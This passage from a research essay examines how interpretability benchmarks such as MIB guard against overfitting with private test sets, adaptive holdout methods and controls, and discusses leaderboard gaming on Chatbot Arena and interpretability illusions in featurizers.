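Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples. An analyst chose the 500 variables that seemed most predictive on both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the reused hidden set. Thresholdout removed this bias, except for an error of up to 4 points caused by the threshold. When the data contained some truly predictive variables, the analyst still found a good classifier.

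The proof here also requires far more data than the experiment used. Its formula gives about 14 million hidden items for keeping 100 answers within 10 points with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

Thresholdout could suit MIB, because the visible data don't have to be training data. The hosts could compare each alignment's public test score with its private one, and use the budget only when the public score had become misleading. But this would work badly for IOI, where the private sentences use different names. An alignment that depended on familiar names could use up the budget even if nobody had tuned it to the public test.

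### Which scores the guarantees cover

The guarantees above assume that a score is an average over independent items, each scored between 0 and 1. IIA fits this form because each pair counts as 0 or 1. MIB drops the pairs that the model gets wrong, but it drops the same pairs for every alignment, so this only reduces $n$.

Lack of independence is a bigger problem when items share a sum or a city. The 25 held-out cities in the earlier example give 600 pairs, but at most 12 of them can be chosen without reusing a city. In the worst case, the test is about as informative as 12 independent pairs, and a host that used 600 as the sample size in the Ladder's formula would be far too confident.

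The circuit scores need more care. CPR is nearly a weighted average of logit differences, because the full model's performance and the empty circuit's performance don't change between submissions. Logit differences have no upper limit, so a single sentence could have a large effect. The hosts could limit this effect by clipping the differences to between −10 and 10. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 4, the empty circuit prefers the wrong one by 4, and the hosts treat both values as fixed. One sentence in 1,000 could then change the faithfulness by up to 20/8,000 = 0.0025, compared with 0.001 for IIA, so Thresholdout would need 2.5 times as much noise. If the full model and the empty circuit performed almost equally, clipping would not help.

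CMD takes the absolute distance from the full model, so it isn't an average over items. A circuit that matches the model on average over all possible sentences will still differ slightly from it on any particular sample, and CMD counts differences in either direction as error. Clipping still limits how much one sentence can change the score, and Dwork and colleagues note that their approach extends to scores with this property.

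Their second method, SparseValidate, doesn't need such a limit. The developer asks yes-or-no questions about the hidden data, such as whether a circuit's CMD is below 0.05, and the host stops after a fixed number of yeses. The chance of a false yes can rise with the number of possible answer histories. If three yeses are allowed, the chance by the hundredth question could be about 167,000 times higher than for a question fixed in advance.

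On a large test, the risk of a large error stays small even after this multiplication. The chance that luck adds 10 points to an IIA on 1,000 pairs is at most about two in a billion before multiplying and 0.03% after. The method gives no guarantee against a 5-point error.

### What secrecy costs

Only the host can check a hidden test for mistakes. One ambiguous question in MCQA's private set could lower a correct alignment's score by two points, and its developer could not find out why. More detailed feedback would help, but every extra number reveals more about the data.

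Some hosts don't reveal how large the test set is. In the DrivenData forum thread *Test set size and final submission selection*, an entrant, Adilours, asked how many medical exams the test set contained, to judge which score differences were noise. The host declined to say. MIB does publish its sizes, which Arad and colleagues list as 50 to 1,188 items per private set. Publishing them reveals very little and lets readers calculate margins of error.

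Hosts also have to run other people's code. In MIB's causal-variable track, developers upload a script that chooses the token for each prompt, and sometimes code for the featurizer. Such code could copy the private prompts unless the hosts isolate it from the internet. Even then, a script could choose a useless token whenever the prompt didn't contain "Mary", and the score would give some idea of how many private prompts contain that name. A cap on submissions slows this down, and publishing the code would make it easier to detect.

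The hosts also have to provide the computing power. A complete entry in the circuit track covers eleven combinations of model and task with nine circuits each, so the hosts must test at least 99 circuits. In *Queue is currently very slow*, a discussion about a Hugging Face leaderboard for language models, staff said they paused evaluations when their own research cluster was full. One developer complained of having to wait because someone else had submitted 11 of the developer's models in a week. If submissions are capped for each model owner, other people can use up the owner's allowance. Capping them for each account instead encourages people to open more accounts.

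### New test data and favoured entrants

Hosts can also replace the test set on a schedule. Developers can't have tuned to items that nobody has scored before, so the first score on a new set is unbiased. The hosts can then publish the old set so outsiders can look for mistakes. MIB's hosts could rescore old entries on new data, because developers upload their featurizers and circuits. The hosts could easily write new IOI sentences, but not new two-digit sums.

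Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, gets new test data continuously. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. But new prompts can resemble old ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

Their main criticism is that some companies could test many models privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

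To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated testing more versions, but they report the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another.

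LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, an amount Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also says that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many models as the site had room for.

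The two sides are partly measuring different things. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points each, so a 17-point gap between them is unsurprising. On average, picking the better of two such copies would add only about 6 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points also measures only luck. The gap between the two versions of the larger model may include a real difference, and LMArena thinks it is good for the site to help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if everyone has the same opportunity, but a company that tests 27 versions will tend to outrank an equally good one that tests only one. Both sides also have an interest in the result, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

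Private testing also gives companies more data from users. When Cohere increased its private versions from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model beat Llama-3.1-8B on 23.5% of prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The experiment shows that data from the same source can improve a test score without improving general ability. It doesn't measure how much a model would gain on the site itself because, as LMArena objects, ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

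Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena will mark the published score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

Interpretability benchmarks with fixed test sets have more reason to publish every score than leaderboards that keep collecting votes, where new votes can correct a lucky score. Publishing every score would also show readers how many attempts came before the winning entry. A separate risk is that organisers who compete could use the private data. Nothing suggests that the two who competed in 2025 did so, but the hosts could mark organisers' entries or have someone else hold the data.

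### Defences in use now

MIB limits overfitting with private test sets, a weekly cap on submissions and a public test set for development. BlackboxNLP does not count submissions that fail the formatting checks towards the cap. This does not add to overfitting, because those submissions receive no score. Neither BlackboxNLP's rules nor Arad and colleagues' report mentions the Ladder, added noise, a separate final test set or a schedule for replacing the data. RAVEL has held-out splits, but none of them are private.

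NeuroMIB's *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* page describes a newer benchmark that also has public and private phases to discourage overfitting. It uses artificial recordings of neural activity with known causes, and scores methods partly on whether they predict the effects of interventions. Because a program generates the data, the hosts could replace the test set as often as they liked with little effort. They would also need to vary the program, just as *SynthSAEBench* needs more than one artificial model.

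## Can a method pass a hidden test without finding the model's mechanism?

It can, if the featurizer is flexible enough to compute the variable itself. Suppose a model's hidden vector contains both numbers in 17+25 but no carry. A flexible featurizer could compute the carry from the ones digits, 7 and 5, and store it in a feature. When we swap in a carry of 0 from 30+47, the inverse featurizer has to return a hidden vector that makes the model answer 32. It could return a vector close to the one for 17+15, which the model would then add as usual. The IIA would be high even on held-out sums, although the model's original hidden vector contained no carry.

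Private data protects against some errors much better than others:

| Error | How it raises the score | Would a private test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the training pairs | The featurizer stores the right outputs for the names, cities or sums it trained on | Only if the private inputs are new in that respect |
| Tuning to the test set | The developer keeps versions that did well on the public pairs by luck | Yes, as long as the private scores reveal little |
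| Computing the variable | The featurizer works out the variable from other information in the hidden vector | No, because the calculation also works on new inputs |

A method that memorises entities scores higher on familiar entities than on new ones, and a method tuned to the public test set scores higher on it than on the private one. A featurizer that computes the variable itself may show neither gap, so we need other evidence to detect it.

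### A perfect match for any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted featurizer can match any causal account of a task to any network that performs the task. The idea is easiest to see with one variable $X$ at one layer. Let $\mathbf{h}_x$ be the hidden vector for input $x$, and choose a featurizer with

$$\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{h}_x)=(s_x,\,r_x),$$

where $s_x$ is the feature we will swap, $r_x$ is everything else, and either one is enough to identify $x$. Swapping in the feature from a counterfactual $c$ gives $(s_c, r_b)$. No ordinary input produces this combination, so we are free to choose which hidden vector $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ returns for it. We pick an unused vector that makes the remaining layers output $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow u}(b)$, the answer that the account predicts. If we do this for every pair, the IIA is 100%.

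Nothing in this construction depends on how the network solves the task. It is a lookup table with an entry for every possible pair of inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|
| We could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended | Yes, for text and digital images |
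| Every layer keeps different inputs distinct | True with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output | Large vocabularies could break this in theory, but it seems to hold in practice |
| The network has enough layers and neurons for the account's steps, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Probably, for most accounts and large models |
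| The network solves the task | Usually, since researchers rarely try to explain how a model does something it can't do |

The last assumption matters when there is no swap. The inverse featurizer then exactly undoes the featurizer, so the network gives its own answer, which needs to be correct.

According to the theorem, a suitable featurizer exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues took a small network that compares pairs of objects and tried to match it to an account that only stores the first object. With 1.28 million training interventions, their featurizer's IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training data, where guessing would get about 50%. With only 1,000 interventions, its training IIA was over 99%. The featurizer could memorise the small set but not the large one, which is a reason to worry about small tasks such as MCQA.

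### Which inputs were new?

The theorem alone would not undermine private tests, because a lookup table for the training inputs should fail on new ones. In the IOI experiment described earlier, the featurizer failed on a random model once the names were new, so it would probably have failed the private IOI test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). But on the task of comparing objects, flexible featurizers still did well on random networks when the inputs were new.

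Another experiment is clearer, because Sutter and colleagues knew which procedure the network followed. Its input contains three pairs of objects. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be true if the first, second and third pairs match. The right answer is

$$(p \text{ and } q)\text{ or }(q\text{ and }r),$$

which always equals "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)". These formulas suggest two causal accounts with different variables. Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that one half of its second layer carried "$p$ and $q$" and the other half carried "$q$ and $r$". At that layer, a linear featurizer matched the first account perfectly and got an IIA of only about 75% for the second. With a nonlinear featurizer, this difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network to follow the second account instead, the linear featurizer got about 65% for the first account, and the nonlinear one got a perfect score for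 both.

Suppose the network that follows the first account gets a base input where only $p$ is true, so "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$" are both false. If we swap in a true value of $q$, the second account predicts that the answer becomes true, because $p$ is true. But the network's two variables would also both be false if $p$ were false, so its later layers don't need to distinguish the two cases. The nonlinear featurizer therefore has to recover $p$ from traces in the hidden vector, then write a new vector that makes the network answer "true". It does this correctly on inputs that were not in its training data.

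MIB would catch a random-weight model in another way, by dropping every pair that the model gets wrong, which would leave almost none. This filter would not help with these networks, because they got more than 99.9% of their answers right.

Arad and colleagues raised the same concern about the nonlinear entry in the 2025 competition. They warned that such featurizers could find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, and compared this to earlier problems with probes that memorised their training data. The warning may matter less for this entry if its extra network wasn't used in the final test, because the featurizer would then be hardly more flexible than an ordinary rotation.

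### Misleading linear subspaces

A rotation can't do much computing, but it can still give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap changes the output as predicted, but through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Consider a network with one input $x$, which is either −1 or 1, and three hidden numbers:

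$$\mathbf{h}=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The output $y$ always equals $x$, and the network gets it from $h_3$. $h_1$ tracks $x$ but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call it disconnected. $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Now suppose DAS chooses the direction $\mathbf{r}=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one. With a base of −1 and a counterfactual of 1, the swap gives

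$$(-1,0,-1)+\mathbf{r}\left(\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_b\right)=(0,1,-1).$$

The output is now 2 − 1 = 1, just as if we had swapped $x$, but $h_3$ has not changed. The swap activated the dormant number using information about $x$ from the disconnected one. Because this works for every pair, no held-out split could expose it. A larger subspace doesn't prevent the problem either. Makelov and colleagues point out that we can add directions that barely vary with the feature, and that a hidden vector with many dimensions probably contains some.

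One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. Here that leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap no longer has any effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. For example, suppose a network stores two numbers, $m$ and $n$, and outputs their sum, but $n$ equals $-m$ for every input in the data. The correct intervention is to swap $m$ alone, along the direction $(1,0)$. This direction is half of $(1,-1)$ plus half of $(1,1)$. The value along $(1,-1)$ tracks $m$ but doesn't affect the sum, and the value along $(1,1)$ is always 0 in the data. The first part is therefore disconnected and the second is dormant, so a correct explanation would fail the check above.

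We could resolve this case by finding inputs where $m$ and $n$ vary separately, but no choice of $x$ would make $h_2$ active in the earlier network. So the decomposition is a useful warning sign, but we can't use it to settle the question without knowing something about how the network behaves on other inputs. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their subspaces. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper.

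### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even when a score is perfect and the featurizer is simple, another explanation may score just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. They might involve different algorithms for the same behaviour, or the same algorithm in different subspaces.

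"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports many circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of trained feed-forward networks, each with several valid interpretations. A search that started with an algorithm instead found several places in the network that matched it. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique, even under strict causal tests.

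A private test can reject an explanation that fails on new pairs, but more pairs of the same kind won't help us choose between explanations that are right on every possible pair. For that, we would need a different intervention or a stricter rule about what counts as an explanation. In the experiment with $p$, $q$ and $r$, for example, one explanation clearly fitted better than the other when featurizers had to be linear, but both fitted when nonlinear ones were allowed.

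Some of this ambiguity may be harmless. A model can store the same fact at several layers, so an alignment at one layer isn't necessarily wrong just because an alignment at another layer also works. The ambiguity is more serious if the competing explanations imply different results for an intervention someone plans to use, such as removing a component to stop an unwanted behaviour.

### Controls that hidden data cannot replace

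*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared interpretability methods on a range of grammatical tasks. DAS performed very well, but it trains directly on the outputs that the test rewards. To make the comparison fairer, the paper adapted control tasks, which use arbitrary labels and which researchers had earlier used to measure how much a probe could memorise.

In a control task, a method must learn something that the model would not be expected to represent. Suppose the real task is to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. A control could keep the same sentences but require swaps to produce "lamp" for singular nouns and "seven" for plural ones. If DAS scored 95% on the real task and 60% on the control, that would suggest that much of its score on the real task came from an ability to force outputs. A method that scored 85% and 10% might be a better guide to what the model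 does, despite its lower score on the real task.

What the control measures depends on how we assign its labels. If every city gets its own random label, a method can succeed only by memorising, and it will fail on new cities. Held-out cities already test for that. If we assign labels by group, as with singular and plural nouns, the control also works on new inputs and measures something that a private split can't.

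We can also run the same method on a copy of the model with random weights. If the IIA is just as high, the score probably comes from the method rather than from anything the model learned. Geiger and colleagues ran this test when they introduced DAS.

The random copy needs as much training time as the real one. In one of Sutter and colleagues' runs on a random Pythia-31M, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the featurizer couldn't fit a random model.

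The control can also be too easy or too hard to pass. The nonlinear featurizer did better on the two smallest Pythia models when their weights were random than after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the trained models' hidden vectors point in similar directions, which makes information harder to extract. A random model's score is therefore not always a lower limit on what a method can score without a real mechanism, so subtracting it from the trained model's score could be misleading.

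Allowing only rotations is the obvious way to stop a featurizer from computing the variable itself. Pythia-410M starts to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps. IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy when the featurizer was linear, but with an eight-layer nonlinear featurizer it was close to 100% throughout, even before training began. This makes the linear result look more believable, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear featurizer may also have learned some of the task, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

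A simple featurizer can miss a variable if the model stores it nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues mention this as one possible reason that DAS didn't find the carry. But a complex featurizer can find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this tradeoff the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose between simple and complex featurizers.

Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never fully solved it, but one of their approaches would suit a leaderboard. A developer could report IIA for featurizers of increasing complexity, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights, instead of a single score. If a simple featurizer scores well on the trained model but only a complex one scores well on the random copy, that is much better evidence that the method found the model's mechanism than either score alone.

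The most direct control is a model whose mechanism we already know. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of such models. It builds on interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until swapping particular parts has the effects that a causal account predicts. That method leaves parts outside the circuit free to influence the output, so the paper introduces a stricter form that also trains the network to prevent this. Gupta and colleagues used the stricter training to produce more realistic versions of models compiled from simple programs, and found that these kept the original circuits. It also worked for larger circuits, such as one for indirect object identification (IOI).

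MIB's circuit track includes a model of this type. Because its circuit is known, Mueller and colleagues could measure how well each method ranked the connections. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table compares these scores with the methods' CMD on the public IOI test for GPT-2 Small, whose complete mechanism nobody knows for certain.

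| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
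| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two rankings are very different. Testing each connection separately gave the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but the worst ranking of the known circuit. Using average values gave a much worse CMD than using counterfactual values, but a slightly better ranking of the known circuit. The results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, but they give little reason to assume that a method with a good CMD has found the right connections.

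Small differences in AUROC may also be due to chance. Random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts, so chance can move this measure by several hundredths, and most of the gaps between the leading methods are no larger than that. The 0.28 is harder to explain as chance. Reversing that ranking would give 0.72, so the method picked up something about the circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can be a poor guide to what happens when many change together.

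The causal-variable track has no equivalent model. One could be built like the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow one of two accounts. The hosts could ask developers to use the same method to look for a variable that the network is known to use, and then for one that it was trained not to use. A trustworthy method should find only the first. Such models may be tidier than ordinary ones, so success would not prove that a method works on Llama, but failure would be evidence against the method.

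### What does a high IIA claim?

Supporters of causal abstraction can reply that many of these criticisms dispute a claim that isn't part of causal abstraction. A high IIA means only that certain interventions have certain effects. In the network with three hidden numbers, changing the vector along $\mathbf{r}$ does control the output, whether or not the network normally uses that direction. Someone who only wants to control the model may not care whether it does. Sutter and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues made a related argument in their reply, that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Asiaee's definition of such scores supports the same narrow reading.

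This is a good defence of IIA as a measurement, but researchers usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the model computes a carry when nobody intervenes. With a flexible featurizer, even the narrower claim is about the model and the featurizer together, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributes. Sutter and colleagues don't reject causal abstraction, but they argue that it needs an assumption about how models store information, and that generalisation to new inputs should play a crucial part in judging an alignment.

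The model's mistakes could provide another test. Suppose a model gets 17+25 wrong because it fails to carry. If we have found the carry it uses, our feature should show a carry of 0 on that sum. A featurizer that works out the carry from the digits would show a 1, because it does the arithmetic correctly even when the model doesn't. We could check this by copying the feature into sums that the model gets right, as Huang, Tao and colleagues did to predict models' mistakes. We can't currently run this test on MIB, because it drops the pairs with wrong answers. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a future version could try to explain the model's failures. Keeping those pairs as a separate private set would need no new prompts, and it would test for the one error in the opening table that secrecy doesn't prevent.
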